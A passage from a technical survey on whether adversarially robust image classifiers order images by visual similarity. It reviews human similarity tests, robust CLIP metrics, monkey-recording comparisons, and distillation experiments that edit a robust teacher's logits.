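Even perfect reconstructions would not show which images have outputs close together. Suppose a network outputs two numbers. The first is 0 for cats and 10 for dogs, and the second runs from 0 for white fur to 1 for black. A decoder can recover both species and colour, and any image that matches a black dog's output must show a black dog. Yet the black dog is at distance 1 from a white dog and 10 from a black cat, so every dog is closer to it than any cat.

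If the species instead differ by 1 and the colours by up to 10, decoding and matching give exactly the same results as before, but the black cat is now at distance 1 and the white dog at distance 10. Neighbours depend on how much each property contributes to the distance, while a reconstruction only requires that the property contributes something. Better reconstructions are therefore compatible with the loss of usable information that Terzi and colleagues found.

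Matching is also limited because it covers only images at almost zero distance from the target. Real neighbours are farther apart, and they could differ in colour, class or anything else. The decoded sequences and the noise test cover larger distances, so they are more relevant than the sharpest reconstruction, but they rely on artificial logits.

Standard networks may also look worse in these experiments than they would in a list of nearest neighbours. A standard network can give a patch of static the same output as a dog, but no collection of photographs contains that static. Among real photographs, Singla and colleagues found standard features about as useful as robust ones for retrieving similar images within a class. The mismatched reconstructions show that images with similar outputs from a standard network don't always look alike, but they don't show how closely those outputs track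 visual similarity among photographs.

The number of classes also matters. Teterwak and colleagues decoded 1,000 logits, many of them for closely related animals and objects, so the scores can describe a picture in some detail. The CIFAR-10 neighbour figure uses ten logits, which can still indicate that a cat is somewhat dog-like or frog-like. But there are at least 3,062 directions in which a small change to an image alters none of the ten. The CIFAR-10 results of Nanda and colleagues come from the penultimate layer, which is much larger.

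## Comparing robust models with human judgements and brain recordings

The two-alternative forced choice task directly tests whether a network's distances rank pictures the way people would. A participant sees a reference picture and two others, and picks whichever of the two looks closer to the reference.

Researchers can give a network the same test. The network turns each of the three pictures into a vector, and its choice is whichever of the two candidates has the higher cosine similarity to the reference. The score is the share of trios in which this choice matches the human one, and random guessing would score 50% on average.

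Most of the human choices come from two datasets. BAPPS contains 64-by-64-pixel patches of photographs, each with two distorted versions. NIGHTS contains trios of larger, computer-generated images that differ in features such as pose, perspective, foreground colour, object shape and number of items.

People often disagree about which of the two images in a BAPPS trio looks more like the reference image, and this limits how high any metric can score. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), the perceptual metric LPIPS scores 69.8% on the full set of 36,344 trios, but 92.4% on 12,227 trios where every participant made the same choice. A five-point gain on the full set is therefore a bigger improvement than it would be if metrics could reach 100%.

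### Robust CLIP models on forced-choice tests

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) has the most extensive forced-choice results for robust models. The researchers adversarially fine-tuned image encoders from CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, and DINO, which was trained on pictures alone. They fine-tuned for two epochs on ImageNet, limiting adversarial changes to 4/255 per pixel value.

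They used two training methods. FARE is the label-free method behind the CLIP reconstructions, which ties each altered image to its original vector. TeCoA uses the ImageNet labels and minimises

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}},$$

where $f_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of a caption that names class $k$, and $y$ is the correct class. This is ordinary adversarial training with captions in place of a final layer.

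The paper compares these encoders with three specialised metrics. DreamSim combines three vision transformers and was trained on human choices from NIGHTS. *R-LPIPS* (2023) is an adversarially trained version of LPIPS. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses a network whose output can never change by more than its input does, which gives provable guarantees against small alterations.

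The table gives the percentage of each metric's choices that match people's. In the attacked columns, an attacker alters the reference picture by up to 4/255 to flip the metric's choice. The CLIP rows use the same convolutional encoder, and the LipSim row uses the version that best withstands attack on NIGHTS.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
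| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP, FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust CLIP, TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 5.8 |

(The paper's summary table has 7.0 for the last entry, but its breakdown by type of distortion averages 5.8.)

The attacked scores matter for security, but the unattacked scores are more relevant to how the models arrange ordinary images. Without attacks, adversarial training brought all four CLIP encoders in the study closer to human choices on both datasets. DINO gained less, going from 90.2% to 90.9% on NIGHTS and from 71.5% to 74.4% on BAPPS.

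Better classification cannot explain the gain, because robust training lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.8% to 62.6% with FARE and to 67.1% with TeCoA. Extra training on ImageNet is also unlikely to explain FARE's gain. Without the alterations, the FARE loss would be zero from the start and the encoder would not change, so the improvement must come from the altered images. The study did not test whether random alterations would have worked as well as worst-case ones.

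The gains on BAPPS depend on the type of distortion. With FARE, CLIP improved from 60.0% to 70.5% on colour distortions and from 55.3% to 64.8% on deblurred pictures, but only from 65.9% to 67.7% on frames interpolated between two others. The improvement on colour is consistent with the colour matches between neighbours in the CIFAR-10 figure.

The standard CLIP encoder seems to compute most of the information the task needs, but that information has too little effect on the distances between its outputs. Lightly tuning each whole encoder on human choices from NIGHTS brought CLIP to 95.4% and the FARE version to 95.3%. Training only a small network on top of the frozen encoders gave 90.2% and 92.5%, so adjusting the final vectors alone did not close the gap.

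These tests cover only half of the visual-similarity account, because they don't compare images from different classes. Both distorted patches in a BAPPS trio come from the same photograph, and the three pictures in a NIGHTS trio show the same kind of object. A high score means that a network can identify which of two brown dogs looks more like a third, but it doesn't show whether the network places a brown cat closer to that dog than it places a white poodle.

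The results also cannot be applied directly to the logits of a classifier trained on labels. The captions used to train CLIP describe much more than a class name, and the test compares CLIP's 640-number output vectors rather than a handful of class scores. TeCoA is the closest to ordinary classifier training, but it also started from an encoder trained with captions.

### Retrieval from larger collections

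The same study includes retrieval experiments, which are the nearest thing to a neighbour test at scale. In two of them, the task is to find other photographs of the landmark in a query picture, among about 5,000 photographs of Oxford or 6,300 of Paris, with 70 queries for each city. The measure is mean average precision, which reaches 100% if every correct photograph ranks above every incorrect one. These are the scores on the medium-difficulty version:

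| Metric | Oxford | Oxford, attacked | Paris | Paris, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.7 | 0.9 | 74.6 | 2.4 |
| Robust CLIP, FARE | 42.2 | 33.4 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| Robust CLIP, TeCoA | 34.1 | 32.1 | 58.8 | 57.4 |
| DreamSim | 44.5 | 0.8 | 69.4 | 3.2 |
| R-LPIPS | 7.5 | 2.4 | 10.3 | 7.2 |

Without an attack, the robust encoders are worse than CLIP at matching photographs of the same building, although they did better on the forced-choice tests. Two photographs of one building can look quite different because the light or viewpoint has changed, so adversarial training should hurt performance if it makes distances follow appearance more closely. But it would also hurt if it merely removed the details that distinguish one church from another, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

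R-LPIPS scores within two points of the robust CLIP encoders on BAPPS but is almost useless for finding landmarks. A forced-choice score can reveal little about a model's nearest neighbours, because choosing between two distorted copies of a patch is a much narrower task than picking the closest of thousands of unrelated photographs.

Another experiment in the study comes close to measuring label purity. The researchers gave each query the label of its nearest neighbour in a pool of 500 pictures of guns and 500 of animals and everyday objects. For ImageNet photographs of animals and everyday objects, this label was correct in 83.6% of cases with CLIP, 85.8% with FARE and 83.2% with TeCoA. For photographs of guns, it was correct in 99.1%, 98.0% and 97.6% of cases. Adversarial training hardly changed how often the nearest neighbour shared the query's label in CLIP, but in DINO it lowered the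 figure for animals and everyday objects from 79.9% to 70.9%. The experiment used only two very broad classes, so it could not detect mixing within them, such as cats with dogs.

The paper also shows the nearest neighbours of some everyday photographs, drawn from a pool of 15,000. The researchers judged by eye that robust CLIP's neighbours were about as good as DreamSim's, but they showed one neighbour per query.

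### Odd-one-out choices

In the THINGS dataset, participants see three pictures of objects and pick the one least like the other two. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses about 4.6 million of these choices, with one picture for each of 1,854 kinds of object. To score a network, researchers compute the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs and take the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out.

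Guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3%. No model can reach 100% because people's choices vary, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that the highest achievable accuracy is about 67.2%.

The pictures in each trio are chosen at random, so they rarely look much alike. According to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), people's choices in this task mainly reflect broad categories, such as animals or vehicles, rather than the fine features of objects. THINGS therefore tests meaning more than appearance.

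The robust CLIP study reports THINGS scores of 50.7% for CLIP, 51.2% for the FARE version and 48.1% for the TeCoA version, all roughly halfway between guessing and the ceiling. TeCoA has the lowest THINGS score of the three but the highest NIGHTS score. Adversarial training with labels may have made distances between images depend more on appearance and less on broad meaning, but a similar pattern could arise if the model lost general knowledge while learning the ImageNet classes. On 13 other classification datasets, average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.2% with TeCoA and to 60.2% with FARE.

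It is unclear whether robustness raises agreement on THINGS when accuracy is held constant. The FARE encoder matched CLIP despite being nine points less accurate on ImageNet, so robustness could have made up for the lost accuracy. This explanation holds only if accuracy helps on this task, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that neither a model's scale nor its architecture made much difference. Nobody seems to have compared a set of robust and standard classifiers on THINGS at matched accuracy.

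A model that does well on one test of agreement with humans may not do well on another. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared its own measure of agreement with several others. Across models, its measure correlated at 0.54 with THINGS scores but did not correlate with scores on a fine-grained forced-choice test.

### Classifiers trained on labels

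The most direct human evidence on the logits of ordinary robust classifiers comes from Reznik and colleagues, who generated pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet models classified differently. They counted how often models and participants made the same choice, and also compared the difference between the two candidate classes' logits with how sure participants were. The score for this comparison is 1 when the signed rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The 17 robust classifiers not used to make the pictures scored between 0.28 and 0.52, while predicting one participant's answers from the other participants' answers scored at least 0.74.

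These logits therefore carry some information about how strongly a person sees a picture as one class rather than another, though clearly less than other people's answers do. Among the 17 models, agreement with people was not significantly related to accuracy, either on ordinary photographs or under attack. Reznik and colleagues tested no standard classifiers, so their results cannot show whether adversarial training improved agreement with people.

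Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, measured the accuracy under attack of a wider range of networks, using 118 models from Brain-Score, a collection of tests that compare networks with brain recordings and behaviour. Average agreement with neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness between models. Average agreement with behaviour explained 7% under the weakest attack and had no significant relation to robustness under the stronger ones. Scores on many individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness.

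The clearest positive relations were with tests that involve texture, several of which measure how often a model goes by shape when shape and texture conflict. This result fits the idea that robust networks rely on coarse visual cues, but it concerns which class a model picks, not which images are neighbours. The attacks were also mild, at no more than 1/255, a quarter of the limit in the robust CLIP study.

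### Comparing decisions with monkey recordings

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared networks with recordings from two macaque monkeys. The recordings came from V4 and IT, which are middle and later stages of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. The monkeys viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes, such as animals, cars, chairs and fruits. The researchers used 100 neurons from each monkey.

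Their measure, decision variable correlation, works as follows:

1. Take two classes, say animals and cars, and one "observer", which is either a monkey or a network. A network's representation is its penultimate layer.
2. Reduce the representation to 25 dimensions and find the direction that best separates the two classes.
3. Project every picture onto this direction. The result, its decision variable, indicates how animal-like or car-like the picture is for this observer.
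4. Do the same for a second observer, and correlate the two sets of decision variables across the pictures of one class.
5. Average the correlations over all classes and pairs of classes.

Because step 4 uses pictures of a single class, two observers can classify perfectly and still have a low correlation. In the invented logits for the brown and white cats, both cats are on the "cat" side, but the brown one is closer to "dog". The correlation would be higher if a second observer also placed the brown cat nearer to the dogs. It therefore reflects differences within a class that don't show up in label counts.

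Noise in the recordings lowers correlations, so Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or network units into two halves and calculate

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the typical correlation between half of one observer's data and half of the other's, and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the typical correlation between two halves of the same observer's data. If $r_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.4 and $r_{\text{self}}$ is 0.8, the corrected value is 0.5.

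| Comparison | Mean decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| Nine robust ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training therefore did not bring the networks closer to the monkeys. Differences in accuracy do not explain this result. Among the 43 standard networks, the more accurate ones corresponded less well to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70. Robust networks are usually less accurate, so this trend would predict that they correspond better than standard networks, but they corresponded slightly less well.

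The 0.57 is a rough benchmark because it is based on only two monkeys and a small sample of neurons. The method also keeps only one direction per pair of classes. Two observers could agree about which pictures look alike and still differ along that direction, so a low value does not rule out similar neighbour lists.

Other studies of brain recordings are more favourable to robust models. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that features from robust networks predicted responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than features from standard networks. The best predictions came from early and middle layers, so the result concerns simple visual features more than outputs. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, robustness to attack was the only measure that predicted how well a network accounted for neural responses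 to naturalistic images.

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. The V1 study fitted a linear map from network features to neural responses, and such a map can enlarge features that barely affect the network's own distances, much as model stitching does. Decision variable correlation instead compares each observer's own best direction for telling two classes apart. The stimuli can matter too. In hearing, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026) found that a robust model had a large advantage with specially designed sounds but none with natural ones.

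### Agreement among robust models

The correlation of 0.69 among the nine robust networks in the monkey study is striking because their architectures differ, though their similar training procedures may account for much of the agreement. Their correlation with standard networks was much lower.

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found each image's ten nearest neighbours in the penultimate layers of two networks, then divided the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct images across the two lists. Two lists with five images in common score 5/15, or 0.33. On ImageNet, this overlap and three measures of overall similarity all increased with the training limit.

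However, as the limit increased, pairs of networks assigned the same class to ordinary images less often. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer. When they replaced that layer in the most robust networks with a newly trained one, the networks' predictions agreed more than before, even though accuracy fell. Two robust models may therefore give an image similar neighbours in the penultimate layer but rather different ones in the logits.

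The trend also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only neighbour overlap was significantly related to robustness, while the measures of overall similarity were not. But *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found on CIFAR-10 that adversarially trained networks with different architectures ignore much the same changes to an image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that robust classifiers with different architectures tend to be sensitive to the same alterations.

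Agreement among robust models is not evidence that they agree with human or animal vision. They learn from the same datasets with nearly the same objective, so they can depart from human vision in the same way. On the pictures used by Reznik and colleagues, the 17 robust models agreed with each other no more often than with people, at about 67% in both cases, but those pictures were meant to make robust models disagree. The monkey study used pictures chosen without regard to any network. There, the robust models agreed with each other more closely than the two monkeys did, but they matched the monkeys no better than standard networks did.

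## Changing the teacher's logits to see what robustness depends on

A student network trained only on unaltered images to copy a robust teacher's logits gains part of the teacher's robustness. No attacked image enters the student's training, so the robustness must come through the teacher's logits. Researchers can therefore edit those logits, train a new student on them, and measure how much robustness remains. Most other evidence on robust outputs comes from describing them without changing them.

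### Passing on robustness through outputs alone

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, showed that this kind of inheritance is possible. They trained a student $S$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x), T^t(x)\big)\right],$$

where $T$ is the teacher and KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The superscript $t$ means that both networks divide their logits by a constant, the temperature, before softmax. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so the losing classes count for more.

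On CIFAR-10, the robust ResNet-18 teacher classified 44.5% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. A student with the same architecture reached 40.1%, and a smaller MobileNetV2 student reached 38.2%. Students of a standard ResNet-18 scored 0%.

Some robust teachers pass very little robustness on to their students. A robust WideResNet with 45.8% accuracy under attack produced a MobileNetV2 with only 5.5%. On CIFAR-100, a robust WideResNet had 28.4% accuracy under attack and its student had 1.3%. Mixing the true labels into the CIFAR-100 loss, with a nominal weight of 5%, reduced the student's accuracy under attack to 0.02%.

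Goldblum and colleagues then attacked the student's images during distillation, which raised the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy to 50.2%, higher than that of its ResNet-18 teacher. Attacking the images is more useful in practice, but it makes the source of the robustness harder to identify, because some of it may come from the attacks.

### The edits

Seguin and colleagues used ResNet-18 for both teacher and student on CIFAR-10, and trained the student on images that had not been attacked. Training minimised the absolute differences between the student's logits and the teacher's. Each training image had one fixed target, the average of the teacher's logits over several batches and several crops and flips of the image. They measured robustness with the first two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard suite. A student trained on the unedited logits reached 30.4% accuracy under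 attack, compared with 41.5% for the teacher.

An invented example shows what the edits do. The classes are cat, dog, deer and airplane, in that order, and the robust teacher mistakes a training picture of a cat for a dog. The accuracies in the table are real.

| Edit | Example target | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.5, 3, 1, 0) | 75.2% | 30.4% |
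| Top class kept, the rest shuffled | (0, 3, 2.5, 1) | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | (3, 0, 2.5, 1) | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust values in a standard network's class order | (3, 2.5, 0, 1) | 87.9% | 0.00% |

Shuffling everything below the top class leaves the student with the teacher's favourite class and its logit, but no true information about the order of the other nine. Robustness falls by more than half. (The paper's text gives 12.43% for this student where its table gives 13.3%. The table's figure has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the mismatch hardly matters.)

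The student is more robust when more of the teacher's top classes keep their original logits. Keeping the top three preserves almost 80% of the unedited student's robustness, which is about 24% accuracy under attack, and keeping the top seven preserves over 99%. Replacing the remaining logits with their average, instead of shuffling them, gave similar results. This check is useful because shuffling also adds false information, such as that a cat resembles an airplane, while averaging only removes information.

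The 13.3% that remains after the first edit could come from the teacher's confidence, which varies from image to image, or from its mistakes. When the teacher classifies a picture of a cat as a dog, the student can still learn that the picture suggests a dog. The teacher misclassified 19.6% of the training images. Seguin and colleagues corrected these mistakes by swapping the logits of the predicted and true classes, and the student's robustness almost disappeared. The teacher's confidence alone therefore gives the student almost no robustness.

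The last edit kept the robust teacher's logits but reassigned them to match the standard network's ranking of the classes, so that the standard network's top class got the highest logit, and so on down the ranking. The student trained on these logits was not robust to attacks on any test image.

### What the students' failures have in common

The four example targets contain the same four numbers in different places. The real edits in the table also only move values between classes, so they do not change any image's logit gap or the entropy of its probabilities, which measures how evenly they spread over the classes. Accuracy under attack still ranges from 30.4% to zero. Small gaps and cautious predictions are therefore not enough to make a student robust, and it also matters which classes get the high values.

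Seguin and colleagues conclude that the student needs the teacher's specific order of wrong classes for each image. Their evidence is good but less direct than it looks, mainly because the last edit changes more than the order of the wrong classes. A standard network gets nearly all of its training images right, so using its class order also removes most of the robust teacher's mistakes. In the invented example, the hybrid and corrected targets both have "cat" on top. Correcting the mistakes was enough to remove the robustness that remained after shuffling, so it may also explain much of the hybrid's failure.

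The missing experiment is to correct the teacher's mistakes, leave all its other logits unchanged, and train a student on the result. If that student were robust, the order of the classes below the top one would be enough for robustness without any mistakes. If it were not, the mistakes would be essential, and the lower-ranked classes would help only in combination with them.

The comparison between keeping one class and keeping three is cleaner, because the teacher's mistakes are the same in both. It shows that the second- and third-ranked classes carry useful information. But some of that information may be about classes in general, since cats look more like dogs than like trucks on average. Giving every cat image the average class ranking for cats would test this, but none of the edits does. The teacher's mistakes are better evidence that individual images matter, because the average ranking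 would put "cat" first for every cat image.

The edits also don't test whether the teacher's order follows appearance. They compare it with a random order and a standard network's order, either of which could fail for reasons unrelated to appearance. One could test this by replacing a brown cat's losing-class logits with those of another brown cat and, in a second experiment, with those of a white cat. If the order follows appearance, the first swap should reduce robustness less.

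Another possible explanation is that the student inherits the teacher's choice of cues, which would not require look-alike images to be neighbours. If a robust teacher's outputs depend only on coarse cues, faint pixel patterns don't help a student to predict those outputs, so training does little to make the student learn them. Correcting the teacher's mistakes makes the patterns useful again, because they help to predict the true labels. This explanation is close to the visual-similarity account, since colour and shape are coarse cues, but it doesn't depend on a particular arrangement of images. Replacing the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones would help to show whether it matters which wrong class has the highest logit.

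### Teachers with too much training

The length of the teacher's training matters as much as any of the edits. Students of the robust teacher at epoch 20 reached nearly 40% accuracy under attack, while students of the same teacher at epoch 200 reached 0%, although the teacher itself was still robust. (The main text of the paper describes epoch 40 as the checkpoint that gave the most robust students. The appendix describes it as the best compromise between the two kinds of accuracy, which fits these numbers better.)

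Seguin and colleagues blame the large logit gaps that a late teacher has on its training images, the only images the student sees. If those images have also collapsed onto their class means, the teacher's targets contain little information beyond the label. The WideResNet that passed on only 5.5% fits this explanation. Its student classified 92.5% of unaltered images correctly, far more than the teacher's 84.4% and about the same as the student trained on the corrected logits, so the teacher's outputs on the training images were probably close to the true labels.

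This suggests that students get their robustness from whatever in the teacher's outputs goes beyond class membership. But a late teacher simultaneously has larger gaps, makes fewer training mistakes and may rank the losing classes differently. Distilling a late teacher on photographs it has not trained on, where its gaps stay small, would show whether students can still learn robustness from it.

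With the teacher from epoch 100, students trained to match its logits were about 25 percentage points more robust than students trained to match its probabilities. A likely reason is that softmax gives the losing classes almost no probability when the gaps between logits are large. A class whose logit is ten below the highest gets a probability under 0.005%, so a loss based on probabilities is almost the same whether that class is "dog" or "truck".

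### Attacked copies inside the student

To see where in the network the edits take effect, Seguin and colleagues made many attacked copies of each image in a set and treated the copies of one image as a cloud of points in a layer's activations. They then estimated each layer's manifold capacity. This is the largest ratio of clouds to activations at which, if each cloud is randomly assigned to one of two groups, a flat boundary can still separate the groups in most cases. For example, a capacity of 0.2 in a layer with 500 activations means that a flat boundary can usually separate the groups for up to about 100 clouds.

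Capacity depends mainly on $R\sqrt{D}$, where $R$ is the effective radius of the clouds and $D$ is the number of directions they extend in. Wider clouds overlap more, so fewer of them fit.

The students of the corrected and hybrid logits had low capacity, almost as low as a standard network's, and the difference appeared as early as the first block of layers. It came mostly from wider clouds, since the number of directions and the average correlation between cloud centres were similar in all networks. In the robust students, capacity increased in the deeper layers, although it fell again in the last block of the student that had only the top class to go on. (This analysis used averaging instead of shuffling for the lower classes.)

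Changing a few logits thus changes how the earliest layers respond to attacks. But each cloud contains copies of a single image, so its radius doesn't show whether a brown cat is near a brown dog. The correlation between centres does involve different images, but it is an average over all pairs, so two networks can have the same average even if their images have completely different neighbours.

### Robust soft labels in adversarial training

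Most later work gives the student attacked images as well as a teacher's outputs. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, minimised

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x), T(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'), T(x)\big),$$

where $x'$ is an attacked copy of $x$. The true labels do not appear anywhere in the loss. The researchers compared three kinds of soft label, meaning targets that spread some probability over the wrong classes. The student was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and these are its accuracies under the full AutoAttack:

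| Source of the soft labels | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing (the same small share for every wrong class) | 47.9% |
| Standard teacher | 42.9% |
| Robust teacher | 51.5% |

Using a standard teacher's outputs for the wrong classes works worse than treating those classes equally, which is consistent with the failure of the hybrid logits. But the robust teacher's advantage over label smoothing is less than four points here, compared with the 30-point difference in distillation on unaltered images. A student trained on attacks gets most of its robustness from that training.

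Zi and colleagues also found that the student's robustness rose and then fell with larger teachers, and suggested that a very complex teacher is too hard for a small student to copy. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) covers a wider set of teachers and reports no consistent trend with their architecture, so the difference in size between teacher and student cannot be the whole explanation.

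A better predictor of the student's robustness is how uncertain the teacher is about hard images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* identifies 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images that each of 60 robust ResNet-18 networks misclassified, even at its most robust point in training. The paper compares two robust teachers, one with an average entropy of 0.06 on such images and one with 1.88, where complete uncertainty over ten classes would be 2.30. Students of the confident teacher averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack across five distillation methods, and students of the uncertain one averaged 50.6%.

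The paper explains this with a theory in which the student cannot represent some feature that the teacher uses. If the teacher is confident about images with that feature, the student can match it only by memorising noise in those images, which makes the student vulnerable. The theory does not involve visual similarity, and its mathematical model has just two classes, so there is no order of wrong classes to learn. In adversarial training, then, a robust teacher could help simply by being unsure about images with features the student cannot represent. That cannot explain the effects of the edits by Seguin and colleagues, which left the entropy of every target unchanged. Different properties of the teacher probably matter in the two settings.

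Other methods vary the source of the soft labels. *DARD* (2025) combines the teacher's probabilities for an image with those for its attacked copy. *Soften to Defend* (2024) refines the labels with the network's own predictions during training, and finds that this improves robustness on both CIFAR datasets, including under AutoAttack. Neither method separates the effect of the order of the wrong classes from the effect of the labels' softness.

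### Human judgements as soft labels

If a robust teacher's outputs are useful because they capture visual resemblance, people should be able to supply that information too. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human classifications of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how often people chose each of the ten classes for each image. If 40 people call an image a cat and ten call it a dog, its soft label is 80% cat and 20% dog.

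They took eight types of network already trained on ordinary labels and fine-tuned each with human soft labels or, for comparison, with ordinary ones. Under a single-step gradient attack limited to 4 colour levels, the human labels gave higher accuracy in five of the eight networks, lower accuracy in two and the same in one. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%. The loss under attack fell by about half, but partly because the networks made less confident predictions, which reduces the loss from each mistake. Under PGD, accuracy was 1% with human labels and 0% with ordinary ones.

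Human soft labels, at least in this form, are no substitute for a robust teacher. The student trained on them scored 1% under attack, compared with 30.4% for the student trained on unedited robust logits, even though the attacker could change the second student's images by twice as much.

This counts against the idea that any visually sensible order of wrong classes is enough, but the test is limited. The networks started from standard training and saw only 9,000 human-labeled images in each run, while the distilled students learned from robust logits from the start. Most of the human uncertainty is concentrated in about 30% of the images, so the soft labels for the rest are nearly the same as ordinary labels. People also rarely prefer a wrong class, so human labels mostly lack the mistakes that mattered so much in the robust teacher's logits.

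Peterson and colleagues ran the control that the logit edits lack. They gave every image of a class the same label, the average of the human judgements for that class. Networks trained on these labels predicted human judgements of new images less well than networks trained on image-by-image labels. For a VGG network, the cross-entropy was 0.42 with the class averages and 0.34 with the image-by-image labels (lower is better). So people's second choices depend on the particular image, and networks can learn this dependence. Whether learning it improves robustness is unknown, because the published attack results cover only the image-by-image labels and the ordinary ones.

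CIFAR-10H can also help interpret a network's mistakes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) finds that both standard and robust classifiers tend to make errors on images that people are also uncertain about. If the same holds for the training images that a robust teacher gets wrong, its mistakes may partly reflect real visual ambiguity. We would still need to check that the network and people confuse each image with the same class.

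### Pushing different classes apart

*Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) assumes that overlap between classes is a cause of vulnerability. If neighbours from other classes instead help a network to be robust, removing them should make it less robust. For each attacked image during training, the method finds the nearest logit vector in the same batch that belongs to another class, and is meant to remove what the two vectors have in common. An image qualifies as a neighbour if its label is different, regardless of what it looks like.

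As motivation, the paper shows neighbours from other classes in a network trained on adversarially perturbed handwritten digits. A digit's ten neighbours nearly all come from one class; for a 5, they are mostly 8s. This looks like visual similarity, but the search excluded neighbours with the same label, so the figure does not show how common neighbours from other classes are.

Their formula for the correction is

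$$\tilde z = z - \lambda \frac{\langle z, z^* \rangle}{\lVert z \rVert^2}\, z,$$

where $z$ is the image's logit vector, $z^*$ the neighbour's, and $\lambda = 0.001$. This does not remove the overlap. Removing the projection of $z$ onto $z^*$ would mean subtracting a multiple of $z^*$, whereas the printed formula subtracts a multiple of $z$ itself and so only shortens the vector. Take a brown cat with robust logits (3, 2.5, 1, 0) and a brown dog with (2.5, 3, 1, 0). Full projection removal would turn the cat's logits into roughly (0.54, −0.45, 0.02, 0), in which only the difference between cat and dog remains. The printed formula multiplies the cat's logits by 0.999, which leaves the order of the classes and every cosine similarity as they were. Training may still push the two vectors apart indirectly, because less overlap means less shortening and a slightly lower loss, but with such a small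 $\lambda$ this push must be very weak.

The method builds on MART, a version of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. The results are mixed. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from MART's 47.5% to 49.1%, but TRADES reached 49.4% and the best competing method 50.5%. On CIFAR-100, the new method had the highest accuracy at 26.3%, and the next best had 25.8%. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, it reached 51.3%, compared with 52.9% for TRADES.

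Singh and colleagues also measured how well the features of attacked CIFAR-100 images separate by class. The ratio of between-class to within-class spread rose from 0.13 to 0.46, but the silhouette score rose only from −0.008 to 0.009. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when images are closer to their own class than to the nearest other one, so a value near 0 means the classes still overlapped heavily after the correction.

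Somewhat cleaner separation of classes went along with slightly more robustness. At face value, this is mild evidence that a network does not need many cross-class neighbours to be robust, and it fits the pattern among public robust models, where the better ones break their classes up less. It is little evidence that such neighbours are harmful, because the correction was so small and most of the overlap remained. It also has little bearing on the logit edits, because these networks trained on attacked images throughout. Information about other classes was therefore not their only source of robustness, as it is for a student that sees only unaltered images.

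## Experiments that separate appearance from class

In ordinary photographs, images that look alike usually belong to the same class, so a test of which one matters to a network has to vary appearance and class independently. For example, it could compare the network's output for a brown dog with its outputs for a brown cat that looks similar and a white poodle that does not. If the network arranges images by appearance, the cat's output should be closer to the brown dog's. If it arranges them by class, the poodle's should be closer, and the distances to other dogs should not depend on how they look. The network could also combine the two, placing every dog nearer than any cat but still ordering the dogs by colour and shape.

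The claim compares robust models with standard ones, so the test has to include a standard network. If the claim is right, the robust network should place the brown cat closer than the poodle more often than an equally accurate standard network does. Nobody seems to have run this test on the logits of robust classifiers since Seguin and colleagues published their neighbour figure. But several researchers have varied labels or pictures for other reasons, and their results help narrow down what could cause images to be ordered by appearance.

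### Labels that cut across appearance

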